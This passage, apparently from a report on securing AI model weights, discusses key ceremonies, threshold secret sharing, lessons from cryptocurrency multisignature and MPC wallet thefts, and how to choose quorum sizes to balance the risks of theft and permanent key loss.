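The operations most like a root ceremony are those a developer performs a few times a year, such as creating a key-encryption key, adding an HSM, replacing a custodian, restoring a backup or opening an archived checkpoint. A developer could adopt the root's scripts and witnesses for these almost unchanged. The script should include the software's fingerprint and the checkpoint's exact name so that a witness can notice a substitution.

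AI developers can also use spare sites, provided that each has working HSMs, current backups and its own quorum. IANA uses both of its sites in normal operation, so staff would probably notice a broken safe or a missing card before an emergency. A developer can similarly rehearse recovery by restoring the key at the spare site and using it to decrypt a harmless test file. Checking each year that every custodian still has their share takes less effort, but doesn't show that the shares work together.

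The root's use of outside custodians is also worth copying for the most valuable models, because one chief executive can put pressure on every custodian if they are all employees. But outsiders are slower to assemble, and according to IANA's procedure, its volunteers have no contractual duty to attend. Full publicity is less suitable. PTI can broadcast its ceremonies because the signed lists are meant to be published anyway, but a thief could learn from a developer's records where a model is stored and when someone will load it. An outside auditor could watch the developer's ceremonies instead.

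Key ceremonies don't suit routine loading of model weights. A quorum of nine people can meet four times a year to sign a few short lists, but they would have to meet every day if a model's servers restarted daily. Delays would also do more harm. The jammed safe delayed IANA by about three days and harmed nobody, but a three-day wait for a key would take an AI service offline.

The outputs also differ. A signature that PTI makes in August authorises one list of keys for particular dates, whereas anyone who copies a data key after a quorum unwraps it can decrypt the entire checkpoint at any later time. Unwrapping keys in advance would therefore undo the quorum's protection.

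A developer can authorize access in advance. Once a quarter, a quorum could sign a list of the approved serving software, the machines that may run it and the models they may load. An HSM or key broker would check each request against the list and release a data key only if it matched. The quorum's signing key would stay offline, like the KSK, and the key-encryption key would be in daily use, like Verisign's zone signing key.

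This arrangement would stop a single administrator from approving new software, but it could still fail as DigiNotar did. An intruder who took over an approved serving machine could send a request that matched the list, and the HSM would unwrap the data key. Short expiry dates and a cap on the number of releases would limit how many checkpoints the intruder could open. A log outside the requesting machines' control would show the developer which checkpoints to treat as stolen.

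## Why have wallets with split or multiple keys still been robbed?

Cryptocurrency provides the largest public record of attacks on joint custody. A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers keep jointly, and nobody can reverse a payment once those computers have accepted it. Many firms that hold large sums therefore use a multisignature wallet. Others use an MPC wallet, whose single signing key exists only as shares used through multi-party computation, but thieves have emptied wallets of both kinds.

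| Theft | Approximate loss | Signers needed | What undermined the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | $620 million | 5 of 9 | One company's systems could produce five signatures |
| Harmony, June 2022 | $100 million | 2 of 5 | The thief decrypted at least two keys |
| Multichain, July 2023 | $125 million | A quorum of servers | All the servers ran in one person's cloud account |
| WazirX, July 2024 | $235 million | 4 of 6 | Approvers signed something other than what they saw |
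| Radiant, October 2024 | $50 million | 3 of 11 | Malware changed what approvers signed |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | 3 | An altered web page misled all the approvers |
| THORChain, May 2026 | $10.7 million | About two-thirds, or 12 in a group of 18 | Weak checks let one participant work out the whole key |
| Liquid, September 2026 | $320 million | 11 of 15 | The signers' software accepted coins that had no backing |
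| Chainflip, November 2026 | $12.6 million | 100 of 150 | The thief apparently stole shares through a flaw in shared software |

In most of these cases, a single weakness gave the thief the whole quorum.

### Separate keys within one intruder's reach

Ronin is the blockchain of the online game *Axie Infinity*. Its bridge, which moves coins between blockchains, used nine servers called validators to check withdrawals, and five had to sign each one. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators, and the Axie DAO, a separate community organisation, ran another. According to Sky Mavis's post-mortem, the Axie DAO let the company sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission.

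In March 2022 an intruder broke into Sky Mavis's systems, took control of its four validators, and used the old permission to get the fifth signature. The theft required five of nine validators, and the intruder got all five through one company's systems. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and failed.

Harmony, another blockchain company, lost about $100 million from its bridge three months later. Harmony said it had encrypted each key with both a passphrase and a key management service, and that no machine had access to more than one unencrypted key. The thief still decrypted enough keys to sign. Harmony then raised the threshold from two of five keys to four of five, which helps only to the extent that a thief needs a separate break-in to get each extra key.

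Multichain ran a bridge whose keys existed only as shares on a network of servers. In May 2023 Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, and seized his computers and hardware wallets. The team later disclosed that all the servers ran in his personal cloud account, so whoever controlled that account controlled the whole quorum. In July about $125 million left the bridge, and the team never publicly established who had moved it. The arrangement also failed as a safeguard against one person's absence, since Zhaojun's arrest locked the rest of the team out of the servers.

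Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, split its signing key among 150 validators and replaced the key every three days, according to White, who keeps a public record of cryptocurrency thefts. On 20 November 2026 someone registered a new validator with the minimum deposit. It never joined the active group, but the existing validators accepted network connections from it. According to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker then probably used a bug in a networking library to run code on validators' machines and copy the key shares stored there. Chainflip has not yet confirmed every step.

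The thief took the first coins less than 20 hours after the registration. Replacing the key every three days would have helped only if the thief had needed longer than that to collect the shares. Having many validators didn't help either, because the flaw was in a library they shared. If no more than 99 validators had used that library, the bug could have exposed at most 99 shares, one too few to sign. For a 3-of-5 group, the equivalent rule is that no more than two holders use the same make of software or device, which requires at least three makes.

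A developer can look for this kind of weakness by listing everything the holders have in common and counting how many shares each item would expose. Suppose five custodians of a model's key have HSMs from three manufacturers, but three of the custodians approve requests on laptops that the company's IT department manages remotely. An administrator who can install software on those laptops could obtain three approvals, enough to meet a 3-of-5 quorum alone. Giving one of those three custodians an independently managed laptop would reduce the number of exposed approvals to two.

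### Approvers who could not see what they were signing

Independent keys are little help if their holders all approve the same false description of a transaction. On Ethereum, a multisignature wallet is a program on the blockchain that holds coins and counts signatures. The owners typically prepare a transaction on a web page and sign it with a hardware wallet, a device that keeps the key off the computer. The device's screen often shows only a string of characters that few people can interpret, so the owners trust the web page, which wallet makers call blind signing.

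WazirX, an Indian exchange, shared control of a wallet with a custody company called Liminal. WazirX held five of the six keys, and each payment needed three WazirX signatures plus Liminal's. In July 2024, three WazirX signers and Liminal signed a transaction that replaced the wallet's program with one the thief controlled, so the thief needed no more signatures. WazirX said that Liminal's web page had shown something different from what its staff signed. Liminal denied that anyone had breached its systems and pointed to WazirX's computers. Either way, requiring approval from both companies did not prevent the substitution.

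Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million that October. In its post-mortem, Radiant traced the theft to a file that a developer received on Telegram, apparently from a former contractor, and shared with colleagues. Malware infected at least three developers' computers. Their wallet page displayed a routine transaction, but the data sent to their hardware wallets gave away control of Radiant's lending contracts. The developers had simulated the transaction, as their procedure required, and seen nothing wrong. When signing seemed to fail, they tried again because such errors were common.

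Bybit's thieves altered the web page of Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to prepare transactions. The altered page changed Bybit's transactions and worked normally for other customers. In February 2025 three approvers, including Bybit's chief executive, signed what looked like a routine transfer, but the signed data replaced the wallet's program, as at WazirX. Although the three keys were separate, the thieves did not need to infect the approvers' computers, because all three approvers relied on Safe's page to see what they were signing. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking unit, according to the Associated Press article *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

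Automated signers can also all fail to detect the same problem. The Liquid Network issues a token called L-BTC for each bitcoin in its reserve. Fifteen servers, each operated by a known company, help run the network, according to defiprime's *Liquid Network*. CoinDesk reported in 2020 that a withdrawal from the reserve required signatures from eleven of the fifteen.

In September 2026 an attacker created about 4,000 L-BTC, tokens on the Liquid network, with no bitcoin behind them. Mathawan (2026) reports in *Why Crypto Security Failures Are Moving Beyond Stolen Private Keys* that Liquid's developer, Blockstream, traced this to a fault in how the software stored the results of earlier checks. The attacker then redeemed the tokens through the normal withdrawal process, taking about 95% of the reserve by Halborn's estimate. Blockstream said no keys were compromised, and Gizmodo reports that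 the signers acted correctly on what their software indicated.

The signers all relied on the same faulty check, so eleven signatures gave no more assurance than one. A daily withdrawal limit on the reserve could have prevented most of the loss even if nobody knew about the bug.

An emergency route can also weaken a quorum, as happened on Liquid in 2020. According to CoinDesk, for about an hour the keys to an emergency wallet could move about $8 million, because time limits in the HSMs did not match those in the rest of the software. Nobody took the money, but any two of the three emergency key holders could have done so, instead of the usual eleven signers.

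### Missing checks in threshold signing code

MPC wallets for Bitcoin and Ethereum have to split a signature scheme called ECDSA. This is harder than splitting ElGamal decryption because signing involves multiplying secret numbers held by different participants. In two common protocols, GG18 and GG20, the participants do this by computing on each other's encrypted numbers, and each must prove at several points that they have followed the protocol. If the software doesn't check one of these proofs, a dishonest participant may be able to submit a badly formed number and learn part of someone else's share from the reply.

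In August 2023 two security teams disclosed such gaps in widely used code. The custody company Fireblocks called its findings BitForge. Its main finding about GG18 and GG20 was that programs did not properly check each participant's public encryption key, which should be the product of exactly two large primes. In TSSHOCK, the security company Verichains showed that programs accepted weakened versions of another proof, so a dishonest participant could pass it with false numbers. Either gap could let one participant recover the whole signing key.

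THORChain, another coin-swapping network, lost money to a related flaw in 2026. It divides its funds among five vaults, or shared wallets, and splits each vault's key among a group of validators. THORChain explains that a group of 18 needs 12 members to produce a signature. On 13 May a new validator joined one of the groups. Two days later, according to THORChain's first report on the theft, the validator's operator emptied that group's vault of about $10.7 million.

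A later report from THORChain traces the theft to three weaknesses in its copy of a threshold signature library from Binance:

- The software did not verify that a participant's encryption key had only two prime factors.
- It did not tie a proof about an encrypted number to the number that the participant actually sent.
- It concealed another secret value with a random number that was too small to hide it fully.

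The attacker took part in 864 signing attempts and made each one fail, gradually learning more about the other validators' shares. Eventually the attacker could compute the whole key and sign without the other validators.

Binance had fixed two of the weaknesses in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain was still using an older version. THORChain's security team had judged each weakness low-risk. In late 2025 it checked BitForge and TSSHOCK again and concluded that neither attack worked against its software. THORChain says nobody had previously described the combination, but acknowledges that fixing any one of the three would have blocked this attack. The team had worked on moving to a simpler protocol instead.

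The explanation is based mainly on THORChain's own investigation. An independent researcher known as Banteg reproduced parts of the attack, but Blockworks notes that this does not establish who carried out the theft or prove that the full method works against a live network.

AI-assisted bug finding may be making such attacks easier, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, warned after the theft, according to Yellow's *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit*. When THORChain's team tried to recreate the attack with the most advanced AI models available, it still needed two cryptographers working alongside them, even though it already knew where to look. AI had also weakened THORChain's defences. Six weeks before the theft, the network had suspended its payments to researchers who report bugs, because low-quality AI-generated reports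 were taking up too much of the security team's time.

Threshold ElGamal avoids this problem because holders don't compute on each other's encrypted numbers, but it depends on other checks, such as the proof against disguised requests. Anyone with a large enough deposit could join THORChain, whereas a developer chooses its holders, so an attacker would first have to compromise a holder or their device.

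In the THORChain theft, separate keys for the five vaults limited the loss to one vault. An AI developer can likewise use a separate key-encryption key for each of its most valuable models. The attacker's validator also caused far more failed signings than any normal participant, but nobody was counting failures by validator. A developer can count failed decryption requests for each holder and each requesting machine, and investigate any that stands out.

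### Why the thefts give no failure rate

The table omits the largest cryptocurrency theft on record because no published account shows that a quorum failed. In October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the breach began in June and that the hackers used a fake job interview to reach engineers' computers. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* says the evidence points to a compromise of the systems that sign payments from Binance's hot wallets, the internet-connected wallets from which an exchange pays its customers. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges let these wallets pay without a person approving each transaction, and that Binance's systems signed what the attacker submitted.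 The case resembles DigiNotar, where the HSM signed requests from servers under an intruder's control.

Bitget, another exchange, lost $387.5 million in September 2026. Donnelly says the thieves used the same method as at Binance, but White's *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* gives no cause. It remains unclear whether the wallets required a quorum.

Loss statistics do not show which kind of custody is safest either. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security company CertiK counted 63 incidents in November 2026, with total losses of $268.2 million. CertiK attributes $207.6 million of this to 11 "wallet compromises", but that label describes the attack, not the number of keys the wallet had. One of these, which accounts for $133 million, involved unauthorised transfers from a French bank's own bank account.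 Without that case, the average loss per wallet compromise falls from $18.9 million to about $7.5 million.

Calculating a loss rate would also require knowing how much money each kind of wallet holds and for how long. Large sums are stolen from wallets with one key too. The Block's *MPC Wallet* reports losses of up to $130 million from a flaw in how some Coldcard hardware wallets generated their keys.

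The public record leaves out most thefts that multiple keys prevented. At Ronin, if the Axie DAO had withdrawn its permission, the intruder would have had only four of the five required signatures and could not have taken the money, and the public might never have heard of the break-in. Thieves also concentrate on large sums, which owners are more likely to protect with several keys. A long list of robbed multisignature wallets is therefore better evidence of how quorums fail than of how often they fail, and these wallets could still be much safer than single-key ones.

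### Approving the release of a model

Someone approving the decryption of model weights has even less information to check than Bybit's approvers did. An expert could have decoded Bybit's transaction and seen that it replaced the wallet's program, but a wrapped data key looks like random bytes whichever model it decrypts.

Suppose Alice and Bob approve request 4017, to open a small test model. An intruder on the server that forwards the request then replaces the test model's wrapped key with that of the developer's most capable model. If the HSM checks only that two people approved request 4017, it will unwrap the wrong key.

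The developer can prevent this by tying each part of the approval to the operation it permits:

1. When the training machine wraps a data key, it includes the checkpoint's name as authenticated data. The name stays readable, but unwrapping fails if anyone changes it.
2. Each approver signs a message that contains the checkpoint's name, a hash of the wrapped key, the public key of the machine that will receive the data key, the fingerprint of that machine's software, an expiry time and a request number.
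3. The HSM, or each holder in a threshold scheme, compares the signed message with the request. It refuses if anything differs or if it has already used that request number.

The approvers' screens also have to show the message they are signing. A shared web page would have the same weakness as Bybit's, so each approver needs a device that decodes the message on its own, with software that the operator of the forwarding server can't change. The approver can also phone the engineer named in the request to confirm it. If an approval fails with an unexplained error, the approvers should find out why before signing again, which Radiant's developers did not do.

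Even with an accurate display, an approver can't see everything that will follow from a decryption request, as they could with a coin transfer. Bybit's signed data determined exactly what would happen to the wallet. A decryption request determines which machine gets the data key, but the software on that machine determines what happens next. The approver sees a fingerprint of the software and has to trust that someone has reviewed it for ways to leak the key.

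Stolen coins also leave a public trace. THORChain's software detected the theft within minutes, but only after the funds had left the vault. At Chainflip, an automated monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft. Chainflip had not connected the monitor to its emergency system because it had produced false alarms before. The attacker emptied a second vault 22 minutes after the warning, and a team member raised the alarm half an hour later.

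A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so there is no falling balance to reveal the theft, as there would be with a wallet. If the thief has also copied enough key shares, they can unwrap the data key on their own computer, and no approval log will record it. The only evidence may be the earlier theft of the shares, or a read of terabytes of encrypted files that no scheduled job explains. Storage logs therefore matter as much as approval logs. A serious alert should automatically suspend further key releases, since this may still protect the developer's other models.

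Victims of coin thefts sometimes recover part of their money. TRM Labs reports that about $2.7 billion of the money from Binance has been frozen, and Mathawan reports that Liquid's attacker returned 3,400 of roughly 4,000 bitcoin. Stone (2026) reports in *Chainflip Hack* that Chainflip offered its attacker 10% of the stolen funds for returning the rest, but the deadline passed with no return announced. Such a bargain would not protect model weights, because a thief who returns a file can keep a copy.

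Changing keys after the theft would not help either. Donnelly describes a similar problem at Binance, where one signed instruction gave the attacker lasting control of a wallet, and a new key would not have cancelled it.

Wallet owners can limit a loss by limiting the size of each payment. Rivas gives the example of a $20 million treasury whose routine signing process can move only $1 million, with a separate approval required for the rest. A data key opens the whole checkpoint, so a developer can't approve a small amount first, but it can add a delay. The HSM could wait 24 hours after the last approval before unwrapping the key, and let any holder cancel the request in that time. That would be practical for an archived checkpoint, but not for a model whose servers may need to restart at any hour.

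## How many shares should there be, and how many should be needed?

Under a k-of-n rule, a thief must compromise k shares to get the key, and the owner loses it permanently once n − k + 1 shares are lost, because fewer than k remain. For a given n, a higher k makes theft harder but permanent loss easier. Under a 3-of-5 rule, theft and loss each take three shares. Under a 5-of-7 rule, theft takes five and loss still takes three.

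Suppose that over some period a thief compromises each share with probability p and its holder loses it with probability q. Suppose also that what happens to one share doesn't affect the others. Then:

P(theft) = sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n

P(loss) = sum of C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from n − k + 1 to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j shares out of n. Under a 2-of-3 rule with p at 5%, a thief can compromise exactly two shares in three ways, or all three in one way, so the chance of theft is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.73%. The table gives the results when p and q are both 5%.

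| Rule | Chance of theft | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| One whole key | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

Eyal's *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (2021) calculates a total failure rate of 1.45% for a 2-of-3 wallet, which is the sum of the two risks before rounding. More holders can help even if they are less careful. With a 1% chance of theft per key, Eyal found that seven keys with a 3% chance of loss each failed about a tenth as often as three keys with a 1% chance of loss each. The 5% in the table is only an illustration because, as Eyal notes, studies of how often people lose or leak keys are lacking.

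### Choosing the threshold by cost

Ray and Saraswathi (2025) argue in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* that owners should choose the threshold that minimises their expected loss instead of adopting 2-of-3 by habit. Their model needs two changes before it can be applied to AI weights. It assumes that when the owner and a thief can both reach the coins, each has an even chance of getting them, but a thief who copies weights does the damage whether or not the owner still has access. It also treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because both require two-thirds of the keys. At the 5% rates above, 4-of-6 has a 0.009% chance of theft and a 0.22% chance of loss, both well below the 2-of-3 figures.

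For weights, a simpler formula will do. If theft would cost the developer T and permanent loss would cost L, then:

expected cost = T × P(theft) + L × P(loss)

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 lowers the chance of theft by 0.71 percentage points and raises the chance of loss by 13.5 points. This is worthwhile only if theft is more than 19 times as harmful as loss. The same factor applies to any one-share increase from a bare majority of an odd-sized group, such as from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7, because the odds against a fault in any one share are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Going on to 6-of-7 is worthwhile only if theft is more than 19³, or nearly 7,000, times as harmful as loss.

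A high threshold carries less risk of permanent loss when holders take better care of their shares. If they cut the chance of losing each share from 5% to 1%, a 5-of-7 group's chance of permanent loss falls from 0.38% to 0.003%. In Ray and Saraswathi's model, the optimal threshold also rises when individual keys become more secure or easier for their owner to keep.

The length of the period matters too, because compromised shares accumulate. If the 5% is an annual rate and nobody replaces the shares, a 3-of-5 group's chance of theft grows from 0.12% in the first year to 8% over five years. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) warns that a threshold scheme left running for long enough can become less secure than a single key. At 5% a year, a 2-of-3 group reaches that point after about 14 years.

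### When shares fail together

The formulas assume that shares fail independently. Suppose instead that with probability c one event exposes every share, for example a flaw in software that all the holders run. Then:

P(theft) = c + (1 − c) × P(theft from independent failures)

No choice of k brings the chance of theft below c. If c is 1%, the chance of theft is 1.11% under a 3-of-5 rule and 1.00% under a 5-of-7 rule. The higher threshold barely reduces the chance of theft but triples the chance of permanent loss. Likewise, the chance of loss can't fall below the chance that a single event destroys every share.

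An event that exposes only some of the shares also makes theft more likely. Suppose two of five holders keep their shares at the same cloud provider, which has a 1% chance of a breach that exposes both. After such a breach, a thief needs only one of the other three shares, and has a 14.3% chance of getting at least one. This raises the overall chance of theft from 0.12% to 0.26%.

To survive any single event, a group should ensure that no event can expose more than k − 1 shares, or destroy or block more than n − k. In a 5-of-7 group, a burglary could expose four shares without giving away the key, but a fire that destroyed three would make the weights unreadable. That group needs at least four sites, and at least four makes of device if a faulty update could erase the shares. A 4-of-7 group needs at least three of each.

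| Spread shares over | One event could expose several shares | One event could destroy or block several shares |
|---|---|---|
| People | A manager puts pressure on a whole team | Several holders travel on the same flight |
| Sites | A burglar opens a shared safe | A fire destroys the building |
| Vendors | All the devices contain the same flaw | A faulty update erases stored keys |
| Software | Holders run the same vulnerable library | A bug corrupts every backup |
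| Jurisdictions | A court compels holders to hand over shares | A court forbids holders to use them |

The messaging company Signal spreads shares over vendors in this way to protect the keys that users need to recover their messages. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Signal splits each key among trusted execution environments of three makes in three clouds: Intel's at Microsoft, AMD's at Google, and Amazon's own. A thief would have to exploit unfixed flaws in all three at the same time. However, all three run Signal's recovery software, so a serious bug in it could affect every share.

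Different products sometimes fail in the same way. An article about weak RSA keys, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "keys"* in June 2026, reported that independent cryptographic implementations had failed in similar ways. Nobody can measure in advance how much buying from three vendors lowers c.

### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), cryptography's main academic society, could not decrypt the result of its 2025 election. Members voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November, according to IACR (2025). The society used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots so that only designated trustees can decrypt the result.

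The trustees were the three members of the election committee, and the society's bylaws required all three to take part. According to the announcement quoted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), this prevented any two from colluding to decide the outcome or read individual votes. The cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out (heise online, *WTF*).

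One trustee, Moti Yung, then lost his private key and couldn't compute his part of the decryption. On 21 November the IACR announced that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result, and blamed "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It annulled the election and opened a new one the same day, with voting until 20 December. Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla, the IACR's president, replaced him, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). In the new election, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

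Under the original 3-of-3 rule, a 5% chance of losing each key would have meant a 14.3% chance of an unreadable result. The new rule made that much less likely but gave up the protection against any two trustees colluding, as readers objected in the comments on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). One reader suggested requiring three of five trustees, which would withstand two colluders or two lost keys.

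The society could also have kept the 3-of-3 rule and asked each trustee to store a second copy of their key elsewhere. If each copy independently had a 5% risk of loss and a 5% risk of theft, the chance of an unreadable result would fall from 14.3% to 0.75%, while the chance that an outsider stole all three keys would rise from 0.0125% to 0.09%.

Requiring every trustee has the advantage of simpler cryptography. An abstract published by IACR (2024) reports that one of the few descriptions of threshold key generation for elections defines an insecure protocol. Even so, a developer should hesitate before copying the simpler rule. The society recovered by asking its members to vote again, which took about a month, but the owner of an encrypted file has no equivalent remedy.

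### Coins that nobody can spend

Prime Trust, a Nevada company that held cryptocurrency for other firms, permanently lost access to a wallet it created in March 2018. Approving a payment from the wallet required physical possession of hardware devices, and the company had the backup phrases etched into steel. 404 Media's *'The Wallet Event'* reports from court filings that the company lost the steel backups, which left it unable to spend the coins.

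Prime Trust discovered this in December 2021, when a customer asked for a large withdrawal. By then, customers had been depositing coins into the wallet for years. The company spent $76.4 million on replacement coins to meet withdrawals and didn't tell customers or regulators for months. In June 2023, Nevada asked a court to put it into receivership, alleging that it had bought those coins with customers' money (Kharif, 2023, *Nevada seeks to impound assets of a crypto wallet firm*). Prime Trust filed for bankruptcy, and that August $38.9 million was still locked in the wallet.

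The loss went unnoticed because anyone can send coins to an address, even if nobody can spend from it. Threshold ElGamal has the same property. A training run can keep wrapping data keys with the public key for years after the holders have lost too many shares to unwrap them, and only a test decryption would reveal the problem.

In another disputed case, StakeHound, which issued tokens backed by ether, said that its security provider, Fireblocks, had lost two shares of a 3-of-4 key, according to The Block's *Staking company serves Fireblocks with a lawsuit over private keys*. Losing n − k + 1 shares, here two, leaves too few to use the key, so the coins, worth about $75 million, would be inaccessible. Fireblocks replied that StakeHound had generated the keys, stored them outside Fireblocks' platform and failed to put a backup with a third party. If StakeHound's account is right, the mistake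 was to let one company control two shares when the key could tolerate the loss of only one.

### What a lost key would cost an AI developer

A developer that loses the key-encryption key for a model in current use may still be able to recover the model, because the weights are also in the memory of the serving machines. The developer could copy them out and encrypt them under a new key. Signal's users have the same kind of redundancy. Connell and colleagues explain that Signal puts security ahead of availability in key recovery because users' keys are so sensitive. If the recovery system failed, most users' devices would still have a copy of the protected secret and could make a new backup. Only users who lost their devices between the failure and the new system being ready would lose data.

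A developer would be in that position if it discovered the problem only after shutting down its servers. A trusted execution environment may also block anyone from copying the weights out, and a thief could use any special route built for doing so. Serving machines don't need the optimizer state, so a copy rescued from them might not be enough to resume training.

An archived model may have no running copy, in which case losing the key means losing the model permanently. The cost of retraining roughly caps the financial loss, and RAND's figure for Gemini Ultra is nearly $200 million. The loss could be much smaller if a newer model has made the old one obsolete. But retraining would produce a similar model, not the same one, which matters to researchers who want to study how the original behaved.

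The harm from theft is harder to estimate. A competitor could use stolen weights to avoid the cost of training, and criminals could use the model without restrictions. Ray and Saraswathi count only the owner's loss, which is reasonable when stolen coins move from one person to another. With weights, much of the harm could fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses may set the threshold too low.

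Suppose permanent loss would cost $200 million and the 5% rates apply. If theft would cost $1 billion, the expected cost is about $230,000 under a 4-of-7 rule and $760,000 under a 5-of-7 rule. If theft would cost $10 billion, the expected costs are about $2 million and $810,000, so the higher threshold is better. The two rules break even when theft costs $3.8 billion. For a live model that the developer could copy from its servers, permanent loss would cost much less, so the higher threshold becomes worthwhile at a much lower cost of theft.

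### Recovery quorums and escrow

A developer can reduce the risk of losing a key by letting a second group recover it independently. The developer then loses the key only if both groups fail, but a thief can get it by compromising either one. Suppose a 5-of-7 group uses the key and a separate 2-of-3 group can recover it. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, adding the recovery group cuts the chance of permanent loss from 0.38% to 0.003%, but raises the chance of theft from 0.0006% to 0.73%, about 1,200 times as high. If the recovery group also needed five of seven shares, the chances of theft and loss would each be about 0.001%.

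The developer can also make the recovery shares useless without a separately stored backup. At the DNSSEC root, the shares rebuild only the key that decrypts the backup, which is kept in a guarded safe.

Escrow means leaving a key with an outside party (the escrow agent), such as a law firm, for use in an emergency. An agent who holds the whole key can bypass the quorum, and so can anyone who breaks into the agent's systems. If the chance of such a break-in is 5%, the chance of theft is at least 5%, however many people the main quorum requires. An agent with many clients is also a more attractive target. It is safer to give the agent one share, or a copy of the key in a nested envelope that two of the developer's executives must also help open.

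Ray and Saraswathi suggest another kind of recovery, in which the threshold falls after a time lock. A wallet might need four of five signatures at first and two of five if the coins haven't moved for a year. They find that a falling threshold is usually best because owners gradually lose keys. If attackers gain access much faster than owners lose it, the threshold should rise instead.

Bitcoin can enforce such a delay because the network checks the time before it accepts a payment. Secret sharing has no such check, so if two shares will be enough to rebuild a key next year, they are enough today. A developer that wants the threshold to fall over time must rely on an HSM or other trusted device to measure the delay, and should have the device alert every holder when someone starts the countdown.

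### Rules richer than k-of-n

A plain threshold treats all holders alike, so a 3-of-9 rule would let three engineers from the same team open a checkpoint. To require someone from each of three departments, the dealer can split the key into three parts by XOR and give everyone in a department a copy of that department's part. A thief who corrupts one whole department still can't open anything. With three people in each department, only 27 of the 84 possible trios can rebuild the key, and at the 5% rates the chance of theft falls from 0.84% under the plain 3-of-9 rule to 0.29%.

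Weights suit holders whose shares are not equally safe, and the dealer can apply them by giving some people several Shamir shares. Weights can also help when all keys are equally safe. Eyal considered keys that a thief takes from the owner, for example by stealing a device, so that each theft gives the attacker a key and leaves the owner with one fewer. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and there are no other risks, a 2-of-3 rule fails 0.03% of the time, while 2-of-4 and 3-of-4 both fail 0.06% of the time. The fourth key makes things worse because, with an even number of equally weighted keys, no threshold balances the risk that the attacker gets enough keys against the risk that the owner is left with too few.

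When Eyal added small, similar chances of loss and leakage, the best four-key rule required either the fourth key and any one of the others, or all three of the others. This is the same as giving the fourth key two votes and the others one each, and requiring three votes.

A veto makes one holder's consent compulsory. The dealer splits the key in two by XOR, gives one half to the head of security, say, and shares the other half among five engineers under a 3-of-5 rule. The chance of theft falls from 0.12% to 0.006%, but the chance of permanent loss rises to 5.1% because the key is unrecoverable if the head of security loses their half. Giving a deputy a copy of that half cuts the chance of loss to 0.37% and raises the chance of theft to 0.01%. A veto works best when its holder is unlikely to lose their half. In one of Eyal's examples, two keys each have a 5% chance of being lost and a 5%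 chance of being leaked, while a third has a 10% chance of being leaked but is never lost. Requiring the third key plus either of the others gives a failure rate of 1.22%, compared with 1.45% for a 2-of-3 rule with three keys like the first two.

### Holders who are away, dismissed or under orders

A share can be secure but unavailable when someone needs it. Suppose each holder has a 60% chance of answering within an hour. A 3-of-5 group then has a 68% chance of assembling a quorum within the hour, and a 5-of-7 group has a 42% chance. Brandão and colleagues note that adding holders while keeping the threshold k the same usually improves availability. Expanding the 3-of-5 group to 3-of-7 would raise its chance of assembling a quorum to 90%, but would also raise the chance of theft from 0.12% to 0.38%.

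These figures again assume independence. Five holders in one city are all likely to be asleep at 3 a.m., and a company retreat can put them all on the same plane. Placing holders in three distant time zones helps more than adding a sixth person in the same office. Spare holders also let the group take one device out of service for an audit or a security update and still reach its threshold.

Dismissing a hostile employee raises the risks of both theft and permanent loss. The owner can no longer count on that person's share, and the employee may have kept a copy. In a 3-of-5 group, a thief working with the former employee needs only two of the other four shares, and the owner can't recover the key if more than one of those four is lost. Each risk rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. The group should therefore issue new shares the same day and make sure the old ones can't be combined with them.

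A court order to hand over shares puts the key at risk if it reaches k holders, and an order not to use them locks the weights if it reaches more than n − k. Spreading holders over three countries may not be enough if they all work for the same company, because a court could direct the company to instruct its employees abroad. Under a 3-of-5 rule with two employees and three outside custodians in different countries, the employees could not open the weights alone, but the outsiders could. A 4-of-6 rule with three employees and three outsiders prevents either side from opening the weights alone, though either can still block access by refusing to take part.

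## Should people or machines release the keys on a large GPU cluster?

A large GPU cluster must decrypt model weights many times a day, far too often for a key ceremony like the DNSSEC root's. Training jobs restart from their last checkpoint whenever they fail, and more machines load a model's weights when its traffic rises.

### How often a cluster needs a key

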